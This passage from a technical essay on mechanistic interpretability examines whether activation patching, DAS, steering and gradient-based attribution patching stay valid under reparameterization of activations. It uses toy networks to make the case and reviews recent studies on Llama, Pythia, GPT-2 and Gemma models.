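As a check, they suggest projecting the altered state onto the convex hull of class A, the set of weighted averages of the class-A states. This undoes the change of answer, and they take that as confirmation that the off-distribution state was responsible. The check is weaker evidence than they think. For both altered states, the nearest point in the hull is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which is the mean of class A. The network gives this point a sum of 0, so it does not classify the mean of class A as class A. The projection also undoes the second change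 of answer, in which the silent unit played no part.

The projection also depends on coordinates. Suppose we store $h_1 + h_4$ in place of $h_1$ and adjust the three units to match. The class-A states don't change because their fourth activation is 0, but the first altered state becomes (0, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Its nearest point in the hull is now (0.25, 0.75, 1, 0). For this point, the network computes a sum of 0.25, all from the second unit, and outputs "A". So the projection shows that the effect was spurious in the original coordinates, but in the new ones the effect survives by a natural route.

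An unnatural state can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context value $v$ and a third answer, "C". The scores are

$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + v - 1,$$

and the network gives the first answer in the list if two scores tie. For the state that activated the silent unit, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores $v - 0.5$. The network answers "A" as long as $v$ is below 0.75, and "C" above that. On the natural states, "C" cannot win until $v$ exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with small $v$ would report a clean change from "B" to "A", and would be wrong about every context between 0.75 and 1.25. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Nobody can test every context, so they recommend reporting how far an intervention diverges and trying it in several contexts.

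### How far common interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues tested whether three methods in current use produce such states in language models. For mean-difference patching, they altered activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct at four token positions in 100 contexts and averaged the results over layers. For sparse autoencoders, they compared 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model with the autoencoder's reconstructions. For DAS, they used 1,000 patched activations from Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how many coordinates to replace, on a 7-billion-parameter model.

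Each altered activation had a natural counterpart that showed what it was meant to look like. Grant and colleagues compared sets of activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. With all three methods, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than their natural counterparts were. Grant and colleagues add that this doesn't make the methods invalid or their earlier findings wrong.

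*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates sparse autoencoders with a different measure, the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. In the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between reconstructions and natural activations was 6.91, compared with 2.60 between two samples of natural activations.

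Grant and colleagues' repair adds a term to the DAS loss. For each patch, they find natural inputs with the variable values that the patched state $\hat{h}$ should have, and average their activations to get a target, $h_{\text{CL}}$ (for "counterfactual latent"). The added term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}),$$

which is lowest when the patched state sits on the target. In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering IIA.

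They then tested a modified version of the term on a small network that sorted simulated activations into ten classes. Two coordinates placed the classes on a two-by-five grid, and sixteen more were noise. The modified term applies only to the subspaces that carry the variables, and they trained on it alone, without rewarding correct outputs. The earth mover's distance along the grid coordinates fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007 with the modified term, while IIA was almost the same, at 0.997 and 0.999.

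Lower divergence was also associated with better transfer. Grant and colleagues trained alignments on four closely spaced classes and tested them on four widely spaced ones, and vice versa. Over 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes, and each 0.1 increase in divergence was associated with a drop in IIA of about 3.4 percentage points. However, the runs used three different losses, so the regression can't separate the effect of divergence from that of the training objective.

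### Which measures survive a change of coordinates

The target in this repair is an average, so linear maps preserve it, just as they preserve mean ablation. The penalty for missing the target can change, because it uses Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. In the toy network, the patched state (2, 1) is 1.41 from the line of natural states before the shear and 0.89 from the new line after it. The earth mover's distance has the same weakness because it averages Euclidean distances.

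Two other tests give the same result after an invertible affine change of coordinates. One checks whether the patched activation lies inside the convex hull of normal activations. Affine maps preserve weighted averages, so a point inside the hull stays inside. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the length of the activation's deviation from the mean after whitening with the covariance of the activations.

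Using a state's probability density instead of distances does not remove the dependence on representation. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that density fails as a test for outliers even with a perfect model of the data, because an ideal test should give the same answer under any invertible change of representation. For example, if an activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1, all values in that range are equally typical. Squaring is invertible there, but the density of the squared activation is ten times as high at 0.01 as at 1. An invertible linear map divides every density by the same number, so it preserves the ranking of states by density.

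| Test or measure | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Whether some input produces the state | Any invertible map |
| Whether the state lies in the convex hull | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |
| Mahalanobis distance from the mean | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |
| Ranking of states by density | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |
| Euclidean and earth mover's distance | Rotations and reflections, plus a shift |
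| The term added to the DAS loss | Rotations and reflections |

Reparameterization is less of a problem for the measurements on Llama models than the table suggests. Grant and colleagues took these measurements in the residual stream, where the known weight symmetry is a rotation, and rotations preserve the earth mover's distance. Reparameterization is a bigger problem inside attention heads.

An invariant measure can still be used with a badly chosen threshold. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. But the squared distance, averaged over the activations used to fit the covariance, equals the number of dimensions, so a typical natural activation with 4,096 dimensions has a distance of about 64 and would be flagged too. The library then labels a flagged patch harmless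 if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large, so a more successful patch is more likely to be labeled pernicious.

### Steering along natural activations

Several groups have tried to keep steered activations near natural ones. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model's average activations for the seven answers form a loop, in the order of the week. Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line across the loop, and the model's answer jumps between days that are not neighbours. When they instead moved the activation along a curve fitted through the seven averages, the answer went through the days in order.

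A path's score is the average distance between the outputs along it and the model's natural outputs. For weekdays, the curve scored 0.34 and the straight line 0.93. On average over four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), the straight line scored 2.8 times as high as the curve. The score uses only outputs, so it is the same in all coordinates. The straight path between two given states is also the same in all linear coordinates. The curve amounts to a straight line in different, nonlinear coordinates, and finding it took some choices that depend on the coordinates in which the activations are stored, such as keeping only the 64 directions with the most variance.

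Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a sequence of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42. But they searched in only 32 of the 64 directions, which made agreement more likely. In their theory, each kind of path is the shortest under some measure of distance. The measure based on outputs would be invariant if they didn't add a small multiple of the identity matrix. That addition makes it depend on coordinates, much as the damping term did for steering vectors.

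*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that steering in a straight line pushed predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve the activations form kept them closer to it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses data to learn the surface on which activations lie. *MANCE* (2026), a method for erasing a concept from activations, is based on the hypothesis that edits along this surface disturb other concepts less than equally effective edits off it.

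Luo and colleagues' method makes no assumption about the surface's shape. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations. To correct a steered activation, they mix it half and half with random noise and use the diffusion model to remove the noise, which moves the activation back towards natural ones. This made the language model's text more fluent at the same steering strength. The method standardises the activations, then adds equal noise in all directions, so a map that mixes coordinates, such as the shear, would change which details the noise hides.

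### When divergence does no harm

Some divergence, such as a move within the next matrix's null space, cannot affect the output. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to the whole decoder. Their behavioural null space contains every vector that leaves the output unchanged when added to any natural state in a chosen set. Linear maps preserve membership in this space, as they do for the null space of a single matrix.

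Divergence can also be harmless outside the null space. Suppose the decoder uses two variables, but only the sign of the first. On some inputs the first variable is slightly positive and the second is low, while on others the first is strongly positive and the second is high. Patching the slightly positive value into a state where the second variable is high gives a combination that never occurs naturally. The answer doesn't change because the sign is still positive, and the experimenter is right about which direction carries the first variable.

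Grant and colleagues conclude that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A vector that doesn't affect the output may still change activations in intermediate layers, so it is harmless to a claim about the decoder as a whole but harmful to a claim about a particular step inside it. They argue that no complete list of harmless divergences is possible, because anyone can reword a claim to allow a divergence that it used to exclude. This seems right, and it means that experimenters have to state their claim before judging whether a divergence matters. Any causal pathway from a subspace to the answer can show that the subspace is enough to control the answer, but showing that the model normally uses the subspace requires a pathway that natural inputs also use.

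On the more worried side, Grant and colleagues also hold that any divergence outside the null space could be pernicious, and checking each unit's range is not enough to rule this out. In one of their examples, a network computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and answers according to the sign of $y$. On natural inputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), with $y = 1$, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), with $y = -1$. Patching $h_2$ alone gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and $y = -1$, which is exactly the source's answer, although $h_2$ normally has no net influence. Each of the four values occurs naturally and only the combination is new. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation unlikely in practice.

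A large difference between base and source also makes a patch harder to interpret, even without a hidden pathway. One can patch a component's source value into the base run, or its base value into the source run, and the two experiments need not agree about the component's importance. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two measured effects is

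$$\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the later computation. If the later computation is linear, as in the toy network, the gap is zero at any distance. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ in one word, the two experiments ranked attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The gap is a difference between outputs, so it is invariant, although the lengths of $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are not. Choosing similar prompts is therefore a cheap precaution.

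### Looking for hidden pathways downstream

In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches worked through an unnatural pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching them off during an intervention showed whether its success depended on them. The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun.

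Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural activations at the patched layer could identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. They scored each measure by how often it ranked such a success above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby activations both scored 0.21 to 0.46. The successes that used the planted pathway therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change flip the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance did better in some cases but was inconsistent, even though it is invariant under linear maps.

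Their own test reruns the intervention while holding each feed-forward neuron in the later layers within the range it has on natural inputs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove some neurons out of their normal range. The result doesn't depend on the coordinates of the patched layer, but it does depend on the stored neurons of the later layers. Reordering or rescaling those neurons doesn't change the result, but rotating them could, because it would mix their ranges.

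The test fails when only the combination of neuron activations is unnatural, as in the cancelling example. Liu and Chen planted pathways of this kind by spreading a signal over 128 neurons and keeping each within its normal range. In the three larger models, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Most of these scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 when Liu and Chen moved the later activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural ones before restricting their ranges, but the score for the gender task in Qwen stayed at chance.

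Searches were especially prone to relying on hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with out-of-range pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on them. In GPT-2 small, they penalised DAS for producing unnatural activations in later layers. This cut the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty failed when they barred DAS from the subspace that carried the genuine signal, and at least 92% of the remaining gender successes still came through planted out-of-range pathways.

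Tests with planted pathways show what a check can detect, but not how common the problem is in unmodified models. In those models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard patching, mean differences or DAS relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is good news for those methods, but the check could have missed wrong routes through in-range neurons. With planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes when the pathway was out of range, but at most 2.6% when it was in range. Qwen was an exception when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from its usual direction and the single strongest component of the activations. In that test, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range neurons. Qwen normally uses these neurons, and Liu and Chen had no planted pathway to switch off, so they could not confirm that the route was unnatural.

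## Whether gradient approximations to patching are invariant

Activation patching takes a separate run for every component, and a network has a great many of them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the attention heads, feed-forward blocks, input and output of GPT-2 small alone. Researchers therefore often replace the runs with an estimate. Attribution patching takes the gradient of the output at the base activations, $g = \nabla f_2(h_{\text{base}})$, and multiplies it by the difference between source and base:

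$$\hat{\Delta} = g^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The output here has to be a single number, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. One run on the base, one on the source and one backward pass are enough to apply the formula to every component.

The formula assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate it has at the base, so it is exact when the later computation is linear. In real networks it can be far off. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimates with exact effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, but this doesn't show that the estimates are about twice too large, as they suggest, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and least squares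 then gives a slope near one half even if the two sets of scores are equally spread out. However, for a few outlying connections they also traced the output as the activation moved from base to source, and the curve flattened along the way, so the estimates for those connections were too large.

### Linear maps cancel

An inaccurate estimate can still be invariant. Let the new coordinates be $h' = Ah + b$, with $A$ invertible. The difference between source and base gains a factor of $A$, and the shift $b$ drops out. The new decoder undoes $A$ before it runs the old one, so by the chain rule the gradient becomes $A^{-\top}g$. The estimate is then

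$$(A^{-\top} g)^\top A\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) = g^\top A^{-1} A\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) = \hat{\Delta}.$$

In the toy network, with base (0, 1) and source (2, 3), the gradient is (1, 1) and the difference is (2, 2), so their dot product is 4. After the shear, the gradient is (1, 0) and the difference is (4, 2), and the dot product is still 4. Patching the whole layer also raises the output by exactly 4, from 1 to 5.

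The estimated effect of patching part of a layer is $g^\top P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$, where $P$ is the projection onto that part. This estimate is invariant as long as the analyst also transforms $P$ into the new coordinates.

### A cubed activation

Nonlinear maps break the invariance of the gradient estimate. Suppose a layer has one activation $h$ and the output is $y = h$, with a base value of 1 and a source value of 2. The exact patching effect and the gradient estimate are both 1. Now store $z = h^3$ instead and let the decoder take the cube root. Patching replaces 1 with 8 and the output rises from 1 to 2, so the exact effect is still 1. But the cube root has a slope of 1/3 at $z = 1$ and the difference in activations is now 7, so the estimate is 7/3.

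The gradient depends only on the new coordinate's slope at the base, while the difference between source and base depends on how the coordinate stretches all the way from one to the other. We can therefore give the estimate any positive value by keeping the slope at the base fixed and stretching the coordinate elsewhere. The discrepancy shrinks quickly as the source approaches the base, because any smooth map is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

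Something very close to this happens at every neuron. One can patch a neuron's value just before its nonlinearity or just after it, and the exact effect is the same, because the source's value before the nonlinearity produces the source's value after it. The estimates differ a great deal. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured both in Pythia-2.8B, on 27,393 pairs of a neuron and a prompt for each. The median error was 35.4% before the nonlinearity and 6.2% after it. (The model's nonlinearity, GELU, dips slightly below zero and so isn't strictly invertible, but the exact effects agree all the same.)

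### Norms, single coordinates and zero baselines

Small changes to the formula reduce its invariance. For example, some analysts rank components by the length of the gradient alone. Without the activation difference, nothing cancels $A^{-\top}$, so the length is unchanged only if $A$ preserves lengths.

Others multiply the gradient by the activation itself, usually because they have no source prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for text that doesn't come in matched pairs. The product $g^\top h$ is invariant under linear maps but not under shifts. In the toy network, it equals 1 at the base (0, 1), but it becomes 6 if the layer stores $h_1 + 5$ and the decoder subtracts the 5. Up to its sign, the product estimates the effect of zero ablation, which also isn't invariant under shifts.

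| Quantity at the base (0, 1) | Original network | Sheared network | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 4 | 4 | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | Any invertible linear map |
| First coordinate's part of gradient times difference | 2 | 4 | Rescaling each unit, plus a shift |
| Length of the gradient | 1.41 | 1 | Rotations and reflections, plus a shift |

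The scores of single coordinates, $g_i(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})_i$, add up to an invariant total, but each score can depend on the choice of basis. This isn't a problem for neurons in a ReLU layer, where the weights can compensate only for reordering and rescaling, neither of which changes a neuron's score. It matters more in the residual stream, where the weights can also compensate for rotations. Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of coordinates that control subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They needed about 100 times fewer coordinates when they scored the hidden activations of the feed-forward blocks than when they scored the blocks' outputs. They suspect that the nonlinearity gives the hidden activations a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. That seems right, and it means that rotating the stream could change the outputs' scores without changing what the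 model computes.

### Adding up gradients along a path

The cubed activation caused trouble because the formula uses the gradient at one point. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for inputs, uses all the points on the way. For any path $h(t)$ from base to source,

$$\int_0^1 \nabla f_2(h(t))^\top \frac{dh}{dt}\, dt = f_2(h_{\text{source}}) - f_2(h_{\text{base}}).$$

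The integrand is the rate at which the output changes along the path, and that rate is the same in any smooth coordinates. In the cubic example, integrating the slope of the cube root from 1 to 8 gives exactly 1. In practice, one approximates the integral with a sum over a few points, and that sum still depends somewhat on the coordinates. With five evenly spaced points ending at the source, the sum is exactly 1 in terms of $h$ and about 0.86 in terms of $z$.

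How the total is divided among coordinates can change under reparameterization. Let $y = h_1h_2$, with base (1, 1) and source (2, 2), so the output rises by 3. Integrating the gradient along a straight line gives each activation a share of 1.5. If we store $h_1^3$ in place of $h_1$, we relabel one activation without mixing it with the other, so the split into components is unchanged. But a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones, and the shares become 1.39 for $h_1$ and 1.61 for $h_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs. This is a decent reason to choose it for pixels, but for hidden activations one first has to decide in which coordinates the line should be straight, and the two activations here are interchangeable only before the cubing.

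If an analyst moves one component and holds the others at their base values, there is no joint effect to split among components, so the integral gives that component's exact patching effect. But each component then needs its own integral. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so using ten points for each would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days of GPU time for one task.

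Hanna and colleagues' edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) needs much less compute because it changes all components at once. It blends the input embeddings of the source and base prompts in several proportions, runs the network on each blend, and averages a component's gradients across the runs. It then multiplies this average by the full difference between the component's source and base activations. Under an affine map, every gradient in the average gains the same factor $A^{-\top}$, so the score is invariant.

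Averaging gradients over blended inputs and multiplying by the total change in activation does not compute a path integral at the hidden layer, so the result can differ from the exact effect. Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the hidden activation is $h = x^2$ and the output is $y = h^2$. The exact effect is 1. The gradient $2h$ averages 2/3 over the blended inputs and the activation changes by 1, so the estimate is 2/3, and using more blends does not correct it. If the layer stored $\sqrt{h}$ instead, the same method would give 1. One could fix this by multiplying each gradient by the change in activation between neighbouring blends and adding the products. In the limit of many blends, this sum is 1 in both descriptions. The input embeddings would then determine the path, so redescribing the hidden layer would not change it. Even so, a component's score would measure its part in a joint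 change, not the effect of patching it alone.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG with five blends on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They used the scores to choose circuits, then gave every connection outside the circuit its source value and checked whether the model behaved as before. The circuits did at least as well as those from plain attribution patching, and on some tasks much better. For subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching missed the vital connection from the input to the first feed-forward block, and its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. The EAP-IG scores correlated better with the exact effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but ranked the full list of connections worse, and were better at picking the top connections only for roughly the first 50. Averaging just the gradients at the two unblended prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on every task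 except subject–verb agreement.

Success at finding circuits is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is accurate. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, exact patching did worse than its approximations on a test that uses a model trained to contain a known circuit. The test measures how well each method ranks the circuit's connections above the rest. Random scores got 0.44, plain attribution patching 0.73, a version that integrates over activations 0.81, and exact patching of each connection 0.28. Exact patching may have scored lower because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples. But it also measures the effect of one connection at a time, and removing many together can have a quite different effect.

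### Relevance patching and its backward rules

Relevance patching (RelP) gives up some invariance on purpose. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference between source and base but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions. In effect, they treat parts of the later computation as constants during the backward pass:

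- For normalisation, the rule holds the divisor fixed.
- GELU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The rule holds the factor fixed.
- Some feed-forward blocks multiply two varying quantities together. The rule halves the gradient there, so that the product doesn't count twice.

When a gradient approximation holds some factors fixed, its estimate depends on how the function is written. Take $y = h^2$, with a base of 2 and a source of 3, so the exact effect is 5 and attribution patching gives 4. Writing the function as $h \cdot h$ and holding one factor fixed gives a slope of 2 and an estimate of 2. Writing it as $(h+1)(h-1) + 1$ and holding $h + 1$ fixed gives an estimate of 3. Sundararajan and colleagues listed relevance propagation among the methods that violate implementation invariance. Papers also differ in which rules they apply. Arora and colleagues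 hold attention weights fixed as well, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not in their experiments.

RelP keeps the invariance under affine maps of the patched layer if the analyst writes the rest of the network as before. In the new description, an extra linear step undoes $A$, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the ordinary gradient for linear steps. The coefficient therefore gains $A^{-\top}$, as the gradient does. Another rule in the same family gives more weight to positive contributions than to negative ones. It would lose the invariance, because a rotation changes which contributions are positive.

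They compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. These are some of the correlations, with attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
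| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP was ahead in all of the 24 comparisons except one, attention outputs in GPT-2 small. A correlation ignores overall scale, so estimates that were all half the right size would still score 1. These correlations therefore show that RelP gets the pattern of effects right, but not necessarily their size.

### Can a less invariant estimate be more accurate?

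A gradient approximation to patching can clearly be useful without being invariant, because it only has to come close to the result of exact patching, which is invariant. An estimate that always returned zero would be invariant under every reparameterization but useless.

Normalisation shows how departing from the true gradient can improve the estimate. Let the output be the first coordinate of a vector after division by its length, with base (3, 4) and source (−4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so the output goes from 0.6 to −0.8, a change of −1.4. Attribution patching estimates −0.8, because the gradient includes a term for changing length even though the two lengths are equal. Treating the length as constant gives $-7/5 = -1.4$. This estimate is exact whenever base and source have equal lengths. Residual-stream vectors for two similar prompts often have nearly equal lengths, which may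 be part of the reason why RelP does so well there. If the lengths differ a lot, treating the length as constant can give a worse estimate than the true gradient.

For neurons, too, gradient estimates of patching effects are far more accurate when taken after the nonlinearity than before it. Choosing coordinates in which the later computation is nearly linear is good approximation practice, and an analyst who insisted on treating the two descriptions alike would lose that accuracy.

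When two approximations to patching disagree, only exact patching can show which one is right. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found such disagreement when they ran EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models. The average rank correlation between the two methods' scores on the same example was 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and feed-forward blocks shared only 23% of their combined members. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%, so the method made more difference than the task did.

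Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since EAP-IG measures a joint change and RelP approximates the effect of one patch. Arora and colleagues use RelP to choose neurons, then test that choice by running the original model with all the other neurons set to their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on subject–verb agreement. This test doesn't use the backward rules, so it doesn't share their dependence on how the functions are written.

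### The second-order correction

One can also improve the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output at the base, Zhang and Wang use

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

Computing the correction does not require building $H$, because differentiating $g^\top\delta$ once more gives $H\delta$ in one additional backward pass. If the output is the KL divergence from the base run, $g$ is zero, so the correction is the whole leading effect, which the output Fisher metric measures.

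Under an affine map, $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$ and $H$ becomes $A^{-\top}HA^{-1}$, so

$$(A\delta)^\top A^{-\top} H A^{-1} (A\delta) = \delta^\top H \delta.$$

The correction is therefore as invariant as the estimate it corrects, and no more so. With $y = h$ there is nothing to correct. With $z = h^3$, the cube root has a second derivative of $-2/9$ at 1, and the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{7}{3} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{9}\cdot 7^2 = -\frac{28}{9} \approx -3.1.$$

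The true effect is 1, so the correction has turned an overestimate into an estimate with the wrong sign. For long distances, Zhang and Wang propose splitting the patch into $K$ equal steps and applying the formula at each one. Five steps give 0.89 in this example. Affine maps also leave the stepwise estimate unchanged, because they send evenly spaced points on a line to evenly spaced points on a line.

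They tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column uses ten-point path integrals for one component at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Path integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
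| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The correction helps in some cases. For one attention head in GPT-2 small, known for detecting repeated names, the exact effect was 0.77. Attribution patching estimated it at 0.17, which ranked the head 27th instead of 7th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. In Pythia-410M, however, a single step overshot badly, much as it does for the cube root.

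The last two rows are odd. A path integral for one component should converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows, but for Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. The stepwise correction levelled off at about the same error. Some of the reported error may therefore not come from the approximation. Perhaps the exact runs and the estimates did not use quite the same patch, or rounding contributed. Zhang and Wang treat the path integral as the limit of achievable accuracy and don't explain why its error is so far from zero.

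Their diagnosis also needs a qualification. They blame the response of the later network for most of the error, and not the curvature of the patched component's own nonlinearity. For attention heads this is true by construction, because they patch a head after its weighted average, where it has no nonlinearity of its own left. For neurons the case is weaker. Let $z$ be a neuron's value before its nonlinearity $\varphi$, let $u = \varphi(z)$, and let $N(u)$ be the output. Then

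$$\frac{d^2y}{dz^2} = N'(u)\,\varphi''(z) + N''(u)\,\varphi'(z)^2.$$

Zhang and Wang find that the left-hand side is 2 to 66 times larger than $\varphi''(z)$ alone and almost uncorrelated with it. They report errors above 750% when they correct with $\varphi''(z)$. But the correction as they write it omits $N'(u)$, the output's sensitivity to the neuron. The ratio also isn't meaningful, because measuring the output in units ten times smaller would make the ratio ten times larger.

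Their other measurements suggest that the neuron's own nonlinearity accounts for much of the error. Estimating after the nonlinearity removes the $\varphi''$ term, and this change of coordinate alone cut the error in Pythia-2.8B from 35.4% to 6.2% without extra computation. The second-order correction, applied before the nonlinearity, only reduced it to 15.6%.

### Knowing when to check

Zhang and Wang also offer a warning sign, the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

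$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|g^\top\delta|}.$$

Affine maps preserve both parts, so they preserve the ratio. In the cubic example, the ratio is 0 in terms of $h$ and 2.3 in terms of $z$, which correctly reflects that the estimate is worse in terms of $z$. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

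Their error bound is less robust. It limits what remains after the correction to $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L_3$ measures how fast $H$ can change. Both factors use Euclidean length, so only rotations, shifts and one overall scale are sure to preserve the bound. This is easy to mend. The proof needs only a number $L$ for which

$$\left|\delta^\top\big(H(h_{\text{base}} + t\delta) - H(h_{\text{base}})\big)\delta\right| \le L\,t \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 1,$$

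and the remainder is then at most $L/6$. Every term in this condition is the same in all affine coordinates.

Patching a few components exactly is a more direct check on the approximation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt many components have errors with the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate, and use their remaining exact patches to check the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using all the exact patches on the largest estimates. A component's error also tends to recur across prompts. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%, with no exact patches on the new prompts.

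These errors are differences between an exact effect and an estimate, so they are invariant wherever the estimate is. The median, however, also depends on which components the analyst lists, and rotating the neurons would change that list. Zhang and colleagues start from plain attribution patching, but the same runs of exact patching could be used to calibrate RelP or to decide which of two conflicting estimates to believe.
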